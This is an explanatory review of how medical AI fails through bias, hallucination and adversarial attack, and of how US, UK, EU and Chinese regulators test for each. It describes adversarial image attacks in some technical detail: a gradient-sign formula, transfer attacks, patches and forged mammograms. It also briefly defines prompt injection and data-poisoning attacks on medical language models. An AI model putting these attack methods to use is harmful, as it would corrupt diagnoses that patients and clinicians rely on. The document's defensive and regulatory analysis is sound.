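# Bias, hallucination and adversarial vulnerability in medical AI, and how regulators test for each

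## Three kinds of failure, and what regulators tested before them

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and applies them to patient care, for example by marking a suspicious spot on a mammogram, estimating a patient's risk of sepsis or drafting a consultation note. It can fail in three ways that an ordinary accuracy figure does not reveal. Bias means that it works worse for some groups of patients than for others. Hallucination means that it produces statements that have no basis. Adversarial vulnerability means that someone who wants a wrong result may be able to force one. Device regulators long relied on a test that measured only how often the software was right, on average, over a fixed set of cases.

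### Predictive and generative tools

A predictive tool returns a label or a score, such as "fracture" or a 12% risk of sepsis. A generative tool writes text or produces images. Most generative tools in health care run on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. The company selling the tool has often adapted a foundation model, a general-purpose model that usually comes from another company.

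This difference matters for testing, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained to its advisers in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). Predictive models generally give reproducible results, even when nobody can fully explain them. A generative model can give different outputs for the same input, sometimes by design, and a slight rewording of the request can change the answer. Users can also enter anything, so the FDA considers it unreasonable to expect tests of every conceivable input. The manufacturer may also know little about the data used to train the foundation model.

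### Measures of accuracy

Four figures describe how well a predictive tool sorts the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and negative predictive value is the share of unflagged people who do not.

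Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. Most tools compute a score and flag everyone above a threshold, so a lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it summarizes the tool's performance in one number, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* lists a Japanese product for spotting COVID-19 that had a sensitivity of 89.6% but a specificity of 37.1%, which means it flagged nearly two-thirds of the uninfected cases.

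Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. If a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity tests 1,000 people, half of whom are ill, it flags 450 sick people and 50 healthy ones, a positive predictive value of 90%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are ill, the same tool flags 9 sick people and 99 healthy ones, and the value falls to about 8%. A predictive value measured on a test set with many sick patients therefore does not apply to a screening clinic, where few people are ill.

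### How regulators handle medical devices

Whether a regulator examines software depends on its intended purpose, meaning what the manufacturer says it is for. US law calls this "intended use", and the FDA infers it from the product's labels, advertising and design. The US definition of a device includes software that analyses one patient's data and recommends a treatment directly to that patient, but not software that only supports a hospital's administration. A foundation model on general sale is usually not a device, although a product built on it may be.

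The United States sorts medical devices into three risk classes, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high risk), and most AI devices are in Class II. A Class II device usually reaches the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through De Novo, and high-risk devices need full premarket approval, with clinical evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted 903 AI devices on the FDA's public list up to August 2024. Of these, 877 had come through 510(k), 22 through De Novo and two through premarket approval. By June 2026 the list had grown to about 1,450, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled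 Devices* (2026), and apparently none of them was generative.

The 510(k) route requires a manufacturer to match an older product, which is easier than proving that patients do better and can often be done without a clinical study. Windecker and colleagues found explicit statements that no clinical study had taken place for 218 of the 903 devices.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees devices, under regulations that in Great Britain date from 2002. In the European Union, manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities appoint to check products before they carry the CE mark. Europe has no dedicated public list of CE-marked AI devices, as Windecker and colleagues point out. This is partly why so much research on approved medical AI is about American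 approvals.

All three systems use an international standard for risk management, ISO 14971. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm from each would be, reduces the risks it judges unacceptable, and keeps checking once the product is in use. The FDA also recommends a companion document, AAMI CR34971, that applies the method to machine learning. The method is sound, but the manufacturer can only assess and control the hazards it thinks of.

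Postmarket surveillance is supposed to catch what the company missed. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which keeps the reports in its MAUDE database. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* drew its data from that database. In the UK, clinicians and patients can report problems through the Yellow Card scheme. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* reports that participants at a February 2025 meeting suspected many clinicians do not know the scheme covers software. Reporting also requires someone to notice the error and connect it with the tool. The FDA generally does not ask for an active monitoring plan in a 510(k) submission.

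### The older premarket test

The basic version is a standalone test. The manufacturer collects cases not used to train the model and establishes the right answer for each by biopsy, follow-up or a panel of clinicians. It then runs the software on them and counts the correct and incorrect results. In a test of 190 cases, 83 of them positive for COVID-19, one of the Japanese products had a sensitivity of 77.1% and a specificity of 90.7%.

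For software that assists a radiologist, how well the doctor performs with the tool may matter more than how well the software performs alone, which is all a standalone test measures. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance on detection software first issued in 2012, describes the usual way to test the two together, called a multi-reader, multi-case study. Several clinicians each read the same images with and without the software, typically in separate sessions at least four weeks apart so that they do not remember the cases. The analyst then compares the two sets of readings, usually by the area under the ROC curve.

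The images mostly come from archives, and the manufacturer may add extra diseased cases, because a prospective trial of a rare cancer could need an enormous number of patients. But the FDA cautions that this enrichment probably changes how the readers perform. Archived cases can also make the software look better than it is. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction*, a meta-analysis of AI that reads heart tracings for signs of a heart attack, found a pooled sensitivity of 92.3% in retrospective studies and 66.2% in prospective ones. Positive predictive values were 80.2% and 47.7%, respectively. The archive may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of studies did not test the same tools on the same patients, and the predictive values are very uncertain.

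Many devices had less evidence than this. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. Of those studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomised, and 12 were randomised trials. The public documents did not describe the design of the other 259.

### Bias: a difference between groups

A medical AI tool is biased when its errors or recommendations differ systematically between groups of patients in ways their medical needs do not justify. The cause is often the training data. In a typical case described in the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025, patients from one demographic group were more likely to have the disease in the training set, so a model may learn to treat membership of that group, or something correlated with it, as a sign of illness. The risk is greater when different groups attended different hospitals, because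 the model can then learn peculiarities of each hospital. Representative training data reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

The FDA uses "bias" more broadly, for any tendency towards systematic error, including error that affects all patients or only those scanned on one type of machine. In either sense the errors have a pattern, which testers can look for by comparing performance between groups. A gap between subgroups is evidence of bias but does not prove it, because a disease can be harder for any reader, human or machine, to detect in one group. For example, dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, also hides tumours from radiologists.

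Suppose that 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 of them in group A and 100 in group B, and that a tool performs as follows:

| | Patients with the disease | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 828 | 72 | 92% |
| Group B | 100 | 72 | 28 | 72% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 90% |

The manufacturer can truthfully report a sensitivity of 90%, even though the tool misses 8% of the patients in group A and 28% of those in group B. The overall figure is an average weighted by group size (0.9 × 92% + 0.1 × 72%), so a small group has little effect on it. Even if the tool missed every patient in group B, overall sensitivity would still be 82.8%.

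Splitting the results by group would reliably reveal a gap only if each group had enough patients. In a test with 100 diseased cases and the same mix, ten would come from group B. If the tool found seven of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity in group B would run from about 35% to 93%. That range includes group A's 92%, so the result would be consistent with either a serious gap or no gap. In its guidance on detection software, the FDA asks for results on important subsets of cases, but those subsets must be large enough for statistical significance only if the manufacturer makes a specific claim about them.

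The public often cannot see results broken down by patient group. Only 28.7% of the clinical studies that Windecker and colleagues examined had information on subgroups by sex, and 23.2% by age. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, found that 77 of 545 validation studies gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the results for it. This gap in reporting matters because researchers who have looked for differences in accuracy between patient groups since 2019 have found them.

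### Hallucination: a rate, weighted by severity

A hallucination is output that is false or unsupported by its source, but that the tool presents as fact. The MHRA's workshop report explains that language models hallucinate because they predict the next likely word, which produces plausible text that can be wrong. These errors are not necessarily concentrated in any one group of patients. One note may contain an invented allergy and another a wrong dose, and running the tool again on the same recordings may produce neither error.

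Testers count hallucinations, and the rate they report depends heavily on the unit they use. If 1% of sentences are unsupported and a clinical note has 50 sentences, about 40% of notes will contain at least one unsupported sentence, assuming the errors are independent.

A hallucination rate alone also counts all errors equally, even though an invented penicillin allergy can deprive a patient of the right drug for years and an invented remark about the weather does no harm. Reviewers therefore grade each hallucination. In a case study that the MHRA describes, they classed a hallucination as major if it could have affected a clinical decision and as minor otherwise. Grading takes judgement, and even experienced reviewers miss errors.

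The older test can't measure any of this, because sensitivity requires a short list of possible answers and one correct answer per case, and a page of prose has neither. For example, a generative tool drafting a discharge summary might correctly name the patient's pneumonia but add a history of diabetes that the patient does not have. A test that scores only the diagnosis would record a success. Running each case once would also miss how much the text varies between runs.

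### Adversarial vulnerability: success under pressure

Adversarial vulnerability is the degree to which someone can force a wrong output by manipulating a tool's inputs or training data. An attacker might alter a scan too slightly for a radiologist to notice, which the FDA calls model evasion. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that a language model processes, to divert the model from its proper task. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training data so that the finished model malfunctions. The *AI Cyber Glossary* from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American health-industry group, separates these attacks from general cybersecurity. A stolen password that exposes patient records is a security failure, but it does not make the model give a wrong answer.

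Testers measure adversarial vulnerability by the attacker's success rate, which means little unless they also state what the attacker knows about the model, what the attacker can change and by how much, and how many attempts are allowed. Changing a diagnosis with an invisible alteration to an X-ray, on the first try and without access to the model, is much more worrying than changing it by swapping in another patient's X-ray, which anyone could do.

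Average accuracy gives almost no information about adversarial vulnerability, because ordinary test cases arise by chance while an attacker deliberately picks inputs that cause errors. If one input in a million triggers a particular error, a random test of 1,000 cases has about a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker can search until they find it. Developers also secure their test data, for good reasons, so it contains no tampered cases. Experiments with altered medical images have shown since 2018 that a tool can score 99% on such data and still fail under nearly every attack.

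### Omission, drift and noise, and where the borders blur

An omission occurs when a tool leaves out relevant information that it had. Omissions are often harder to spot than hallucinations because the reader sees nothing wrong on the page. A strict guardrail, a component that checks or blocks a model's inputs or outputs, can suppress invented answers but also make the tool decline questions that it had the material to answer. Participants in the MHRA's workshop compared this to the trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. A low hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the omission rate.

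Drift is a change in a tool's performance or behaviour over time after release. Often the model stays the same while its surroundings change. The FDA's glossary lists shifts in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods as causes. Noise is the remaining ordinary error found in every diagnostic test, with no pattern by group and no attacker. For example, a tool may miss a faint fracture in one patient and catch a similar one in the next.

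A single failure can belong to more than one of these kinds. An omission or hallucination that turns up mostly in the notes of patients who speak a second language is also bias. If rewording a question changes a model's answer, the same weakness can cause noise for ordinary users and be exploited by an attacker who tries wordings until one works. The FDA's draft guidance lists bias and drift among the effects an attacker can cause by tampering with training data or gradually shifting the inputs. Someone who monitors only accuracy cannot tell whether a change came from an attack or from the hospital buying a new scanner.

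Participants in the MHRA's workshop described another awkward case, which they called "faithfulness hallucinations". The output is factually correct, but the model has drawn on general knowledge outside the device's scope or training data. Fact-checking would miss this error, but comparing the output with the source it should rest on would catch it. That comparison is the better test for a medical device because the manufacturer validated the tool only within its scope.

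Such errors can change whether a tool counts as a medical device. The FDA gives the example of software meant to summarise a conversation between a patient and a clinician, which may hallucinate a diagnosis that neither of them mentioned. Software that makes a diagnosis can be a medical device.

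## 2018 to 2025: altered images, and security as a condition of approval

On 11 April 2018 the FDA announced that it had approved the first AI system to make a diagnosis from images without a clinician's input. The system checks photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, the eye damage that diabetes can cause. Within days, Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* that they had built a model for the same task and cut its accuracy from 91% to zero by changing the photographs in ways no person could see.

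The researchers changed only the images that went into the software, without breaking into the software itself. A doctor, a billing clerk or an insurer might be able to do the same. The security rules that the US Congress and the FDA have written since then deal mainly with break-ins, so a tool can satisfy them and still fail on an altered image.

### Why a tiny change can flip the answer

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528 of them, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and reports disease if the total is high enough. If someone changes every number by the same tiny amount, increasing it where the weight is positive and decreasing it where the weight is negative, each change has little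 effect alone, but they all raise the total.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) expresses this as a formula. If an image has n numbers, the weights have an average size of m and each number changes by ε (epsilon), the total moves by ε × m × n. For example, if an image has about 150,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, the average weight is 0.01 and each value changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the total moves by about 5.9. In a logistic model, which converts the total into a probability, that is enough to raise the estimated chance of disease from 5% to 95%.

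Random noise of the same size would typically move the total in this example by only about 0.015, because the upward and downward pushes would mostly cancel. A manufacturer who tests a tool on noisy scans therefore learns very little about how well it would withstand an attack.

A modern neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum. But Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave much like one over short distances, because designers choose nearly linear components that are easier to train. That led them to the textbook formula for an adversarial image:

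x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the altered image and y is the correct label. θ (theta) is the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The gradient, ∇ₓL, is the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, +1 or −1, and ε sets how far each pixel value moves. A developer trains the model by adjusting θ to reduce the loss on a fixed set of images, whereas the attacker leaves θ fixed and adjusts the image to increase the loss.

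This version takes a single step. Stronger methods take many small steps and recalculate the slope each time, while keeping the total change to any pixel value within ε. The best known is projected gradient descent.

Calculating the gradient requires θ, so the formula works directly only for a "white-box" attacker, who has a copy of the model. A "black-box" attacker can at most submit images and read the answers. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, add that a limit on the number of submissions restricts this attacker further. However, a black-box attacker can train a substitute model on the same task, use it to calculate the changes, and try the altered images on the target. This often succeeds because different models trained on different data tend to make the same mistakes on the same altered images.

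Keeping a model secret is therefore only a partial defence, and probably a weaker one in medicine than elsewhere. Finlayson and colleagues point out that nearly all the most successful published medical classifiers started from one of a few standard networks. Keeping the training data secret may not help much either. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* (Joel, Avesta and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which researchers fooled medical models with changes calculated without any medical images.

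### Attacks on eye, chest and skin images

Finlayson and colleagues tried both kinds of attack on three models they had built to resemble leading published systems. One detected diabetic retinopathy serious enough to need a specialist, one detected a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and one detected melanoma in close-up photographs of moles. For the black-box attack, they calculated the changes to the images using a separately trained model with the same architecture as the target.

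They also tested visible patches, which look like a sticker placed on the picture. An attacker can calculate a patch once and use it on any image. As a control, they pasted in patches made from real images that the model had most confidently assigned to the wrong class. The table gives the accuracy of each model.

| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
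| Invisible change, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Invisible change, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Calculated patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Calculated patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Patch from a real image (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The control patches did far less damage than the calculated ones, so covering part of the picture cannot explain the result. The models' confidence was also no lower when they were wrong. It averaged between 90% and 96% on unaltered images and 100% on images with invisible white-box changes. A hospital that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would have caught none of these altered images.

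The attacker in the black-box experiment did not have the target model but knew its architecture, and an outsider who guessed the architecture wrong might get worse results. The experiment also did not test any commercial products. Still, the attacks worked on three tasks on which AI was already well known for matching specialists.

### The argument from billing fraud

Finlayson and colleagues thought the most likely motive for such attacks was money. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate they cite put medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Some doctors and hospitals already choose billing codes that pay more than the treatment justifies, and insurers use software to catch them. If insurers began to require an algorithm to confirm a diagnosis before they paid, anyone able to manipulate its answer could control the payment.

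Their main example starts from the case of a Florida dermatologist who received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. To prevent such fraud, an insurer could require a classifier to confirm from a photograph that each mole needs surgery. A dishonest dermatologist could then alter the photographs. If he altered only those of borderline moles, on which experts disagree, a human auditor would have trouble proving fraud. Conversely, an insurer that had to pay for eye surgery whenever an algorithm found retinopathy could alter mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified.

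Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) published a shorter version for doctors and policymakers, *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, in *Science*. They describe how such a contest might escalate. Fraudsters would first send in photographs of other patients' moles, and insurers would start checking that each image belonged to the right patient. Invisible changes would become worth the trouble only after that, because they leave the patient's identifying features intact.

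The article also describes behaviour that is harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society, a medical association, advised doctors treating patients with obesity to bill for the conditions that make up "metabolic syndrome", such as high blood pressure, rather than for the syndrome itself, because insurers were likely to refuse that claim. Every code on such a claim is accurate, but the doctor has chosen the combination to avoid a refusal. A dermatologist who photographs a mole from the angle that produces the desired result is doing something similar. Researchers have shown that rotating an image can be enough to make a classifier mislabel it.

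Fraud of this general kind is common, which is strong evidence for the motive, but there was little evidence for the opportunity when the article came out. Samuel Finlayson, its lead author, conceded in a blog post, *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (2019), that he could not find any insurer or regulator using image-reading AI to approve anything.

### Forged mammograms

An invisible change to an image may not harm the patient, because a radiologist who looks at the image will still read it correctly and may notice that the software is wrong. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, tested changes that might fool both the radiologist and the software. They used a generative adversarial network, a type of AI that learns to produce realistic images, to add cancerous-looking tissue to normal mammograms and remove it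 from mammograms of women with cancer.

The team collected 4,346 images from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. They trained a diagnostic model on 80% of the data and kept 10% for the final test. On the 438 real test images, the model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 and classified 363 images correctly. When the researchers gave it forged versions of those 363 images, its answer changed on 251 of them, or 69.1%.

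Erasing a cancer from the image changed the model's result in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), while inserting one changed it in 209 of 319 (65.5%). Erasure is more dangerous, because a woman whose cancer is missed may wait a year or more for her next mammogram. But the erasure figure is based on only 44 cases, and the model had found only 59.5% of the real cancers before the images were altered.

Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them forged, was real. They identified between 29% and 71% of the forgeries. Experience did not clearly help. The radiologist with 14 years in the field caught 29%, and the one with seven years caught 71%. Next, the researchers showed them 100 forgeries beside the originals and tested them again on new images. Two radiologists improved clearly, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced dropped from 44% to 27%. The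 training also made two of the five more likely to reject real mammograms.

The detection rate could be higher or lower in a clinic. These radiologists knew that some images might be fake, while a radiologist with a full list of patients has no reason to suspect it. But they had no earlier scans or clinical notes, and a radiologist who had them would question a tumour that vanished between one year's mammogram and the next.

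The 69.1% also measures something different from the figures in the 2018 experiments. When a model reports cancer on an image altered to show a convincing tumour, its output is correct for that image. The forger has deceived everyone who relies on the image, with or without AI. Making the model more robust would not solve that problem, and might not be desirable. Hospitals would need a way to prove that an image is the one the scanner took.

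Finlayson and colleagues had proposed such a method in *Science*. The scanner would compute a digital fingerprint of each image when it was captured and store it securely. Anyone could later recompute the fingerprint to check whether the file had changed. This would catch both forged tumours and invisible changes, but not a patch on the camera lens or a carefully chosen angle, because those alter what the camera records. Hospitals would also have to install systems that can store the fingerprints, and hospital software is notoriously slow to change.

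### Altered images are easier to detect than to resist

Medical classifiers appear to be easier to fool than those that sort everyday photographs. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked models for the same three tasks as the 2018 study. A change of at most 1/255 per pixel value cut accuracy to below 1% with each of the three stronger white-box methods they tried. Attacks on everyday photographs often need more than 8/255. The researchers suggest that one cause is the large amount of fine texture in medical images, which models respond to even where it is unrelated to the disease. They put more weight on developers' use of very large networks, built to tell apart a thousand kinds of object, for what is often a yes-or-no question.

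The same study found that altered medical images could be detected from the internal signals a neural network produces as it processes an image. These signals were quite unlike those from normal images, and simple detectors trained on them separated altered from unaltered images with an area under the ROC curve above 0.98 for every attack and every type of image. On everyday photographs, similar detectors often score below 0.80 against some of the same attacks. Ma and colleagues found that the changes drew the model's attention away from the lesion to irrelevant parts of the picture, which makes altered images easier to detect.

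This result holds for attackers who ignore the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can look for a change that fools both it and the classifier. Gilmer and colleagues note that two computer science researchers, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, had already defeated many published detectors this way. Ma and colleagues themselves expected that attacks aimed at the diseased part of the image might be harder to detect.

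Joel and colleagues' best detector identified altered lung CT scans and mammograms with 100% accuracy, and brain MRI scans with 90%, when pixel values changed by up to 0.004 (about 1/255). It was less accurate on smaller changes, but those are also less likely to alter the diagnosis.

A more practical difficulty is that real attacks would be rare. Researchers usually test detectors on sets in which half the images are altered. If only one image in 100,000 were altered, a detector that caught 99% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1% of genuine ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each attack it found. Staff would soon stop paying attention to the alarms.

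### What adversarial training gains and costs

The main alternative is to make the model itself harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answer for the altered images. In symbols, the developer looks for the parameters that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with no element of δ larger than ε

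where δ (delta) is the change to the image. The inner part finds the most damaging change within the limit, and the outer part adjusts the model to do as well as possible in spite of it. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version on handwritten digits, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images. A model that has learned to ignore small changes may also ignore small details that matter for the diagnosis. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found clear losses in accuracy on small sets of knee MRI and lung CT scans. With 191,027 chest X-rays, the loss was smaller. It disappeared when they gave the network one set of normalisation layers (which rescale its internal signals) for ordinary images and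 another for altered images.

That is encouraging, but it does not quite show that a hospital can have both accuracy and robustness. The layers for ordinary images preserve accuracy because adversarial training has not smoothed them out, but that smoothing is what provides resistance to attack. In use, images arrive without a label showing whether they have been altered, so nothing indicates which layers the tool should use.

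The adversarially trained model also still performed worse on some diseases. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, it did slightly worse than the standard model on an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and partial lung collapse. On pneumonia, which appeared in only 2.4% of the training images, it was less accurate and less stable even on X-rays from the original source. Adversarial training seems to reduce performance most on rare conditions, much as models perform worst for small groups of patients when developers have little data about them.

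Adversarial training also had one benefit unrelated to attacks. Six radiologists rated heat maps of the pixels that had influenced each result, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). For chest X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the standard model and 2.69 for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training seems to make models rely more on features that a doctor would recognise, which might justify some of its drawbacks even where nobody expects an attack.

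Joel and colleagues compared detection and adversarial training directly, on test sets in which half the images were altered:

| Accuracy | Lung CT | Mammograms | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector only | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training only | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

Neither defence was best for every type of image, and using both was best only for lung CT. The models for CT and mammograms were right only about 76% of the time on unaltered images, so a detector that discarded the altered ones restored them to roughly that accuracy. A manufacturer has to test each option on its own product because it can't pick a defence from a table like this one.

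A model's design may protect it from altered images as much as an added defence does. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* (Zbrzezny and Grzybowski, 2023) reviews an experiment on two systems for detecting diabetic retinopathy. Altered images cut accuracy by 45% in a standard neural network, but by only 0.6% in a system built around detecting specific lesions. The attackers had calculated the changes on a third model, also a neural network, so the lesion-based system may have done well partly because it resembled that model less.

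### Would an attacker bother?

Critics of this research object that someone who can alter a patient's scan can probably also delete it, swap it for another patient's or change the written report, all without any knowledge of AI. A defence against tiny pixel changes adds little security if the attacker has an easier way to reach the same goal. Gilmer and colleagues made the general case in 2018, arguing that most work on defences concerned "toy games" unrelated to any actual security problem, and that researchers should describe a realistic attacker before claiming to stop one.

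The objection is convincing for sabotage. The attacks known to have disrupted hospitals were crude. The FDA's examples in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) include the WannaCry ransomware, which affected hospitals and devices around the world, and a 2020 attack on a German hospital that forced patients to go elsewhere. Finlayson did not expect people to use adversarial images to hurt patients. He noted in his blog post that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, but few people seemed motivated to do it.

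The objection is weaker against fraud because a fraudster, unlike a saboteur, needs a file that will survive an audit. Images of the retina, the chest and the skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer can discover a swap by comparing a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Many doctors who would never submit another patient's photograph might be comfortable choosing the most favourable of several genuine ones. Finlayson thought this more plausible than adding invisible noise, and it counts as an attack under the broad definition that Gilmer and colleagues use, which covers any input that someone chose to cause an error. Most of the defences described above do not prevent it, because they assume a small change to an image that the model would otherwise have read correctly.

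The danger from an altered image depends mostly on who supplies it and what they stand to gain. Finlayson suggested asking whether the people who send data to an algorithm have different interests from the people who run it. They usually do not when a hospital uses AI to help its own radiologists, but they do when an insurer uses AI to check doctors' claims. The risk is also greater when no clinician looks at the image, as with the retinal system of 2018, because nobody would notice that a healthy eye had received a diagnosis.

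In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote in *Science* that nobody had yet found a sophisticated attack of this kind in health care. The later experiments described here all took place in laboratories, and Zhou and colleagues in 2021 and Joel and colleagues in 2023 still described the danger as a possibility. The lack of cases is only modest evidence of safety, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis. Finlayson, when asked whether adversarial attacks were the biggest concern about AI in health care, replied "Nowhere close!" and ranked biased models and changes in patient populations higher. Since 2024, researchers have turned to prompt injection and data poisoning of medical language models, neither of which requires calculations on pixels.

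### US law requires a security plan

In December 2022, the US Congress added section 524B, on device security, to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. That includes most AI products on sale. The section took effect on 29 March 2023. Won and Shapiro (2023) told manufacturers in *It's the Law Now* that the FDA would add it to the "refuse to accept" checklist on 1 October of that year. The checklist lets the agency turn away an incomplete application before reviewing it.

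The text, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, sets four requirements for the manufacturer. It must submit a plan to find and fix security weaknesses after the product goes on sale. It must maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security and must issue updates, which are due as soon as possible if a critical weakness could cause uncontrolled risks. It must provide a software bill of materials, a list of all the product's components, including those from other companies. It must also meet any further requirements that the government sets by regulation.

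None of this obliges a manufacturer to attack its own model and report how often the attack works. A bill of materials can show that a product contains a software library with a known flaw, but not that changing each pixel value by 1/255 turns "healthy" into "cancer". The duty to issue updates also suits ordinary software better than AI. A programmer can often fix a coding error in days, but no patch makes a classifier immune to altered images, and retraining it may lower its accuracy. The fourth demand is the most promising for AI, because it would let the government require attack tests without a new law.

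The FDA sets out its expectations in the guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*. The current edition, dated 3 February 2026, replaced one from June 2025. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reported that some of the revisions aligned the guidance with the FDA's new quality-management rules, which had taken effect on 2 February. In June 2026, Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* still described the February edition as the latest and noted that its recommendations are not binding.

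The guidance covers more devices than the law does, because it applies to all devices with software, whether or not they can connect to a network. This is useful because an altered image can also arrive on a disc. The guidance recommends that manufacturers model the threats to the product, assess the risks, describe the security architecture and test the result. The tests include penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the product as an intruder would. But the guidance has no heading on attacks on machine-learning models and sets no acceptable attack success rate. Whether the specialists try an altered scan depends on whether the manufacturer listed that threat.

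The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices names several threats, including model evasion, data poisoning, theft or reconstruction of a model or its training data, and leaks of private information. It asks manufacturers to explain why their security testing suits these threats, and mentions penetration testing and fuzz testing, which means feeding the software large numbers of malformed inputs to see whether it breaks. Fuzz testing is good at finding crashes but poor at finding adversarial images, because these are valid files that the software processes normally, and random changes almost never produce them. The draft therefore recognizes model evasion as a threat but asks for documents and general security tests, without a measured success rate for attacks.

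### The European Union and China name the attack itself

The EU's AI Act is binding and explicitly mentions adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. High-risk systems include most AI medical devices that a notified body must check. Where appropriate, manufacturers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model err. These obligations apply to medical devices later than to most other products.

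Manufacturers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to state the level of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested it. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 defines an "appropriate" level or specifies which attacks to run, how much an attacker may change or what success rate would be too high. Article 15 tells the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that agreed methods did not exist when the law passed. Until they do, a notified body could accept a measured attack success rate, a penetration test or a well-argued document.

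Article 15 also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties". That phrase describes a hacker, but not a dermatologist who is authorised to submit images to an insurer's system and alters them first. The separate wording on deceptive inputs is not limited to unauthorised parties, so it probably covers the dermatologist too.

China's device regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, published a guideline for reviewing AI medical devices in March 2022. It appears to come closest to testing the model itself, because it treats robustness as part of an algorithm's performance, not only of its security. It refers to both stress testing, which checks whether a tool fails on rare or unusual real cases, such as images from an uncommon scanner or of unusual anatomy, and adversarial testing, in which someone tries to build inputs that cause errors. The guideline does not seem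 to set a maximum success rate for attacks.

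## 2019 to 2022: evidence that accuracy differs between patient groups

A medical AI tool can be less accurate for one group of patients than another even when no one attacks it. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers found several causes, which need different remedies. A model may learn to predict the wrong thing, learn from records that contain doctors' mistakes, train on too few patients from one group, or pick up cues about who the patient is. Some of the reported gaps also depended on how the researchers had put together their test.

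### Predicting cost instead of illness

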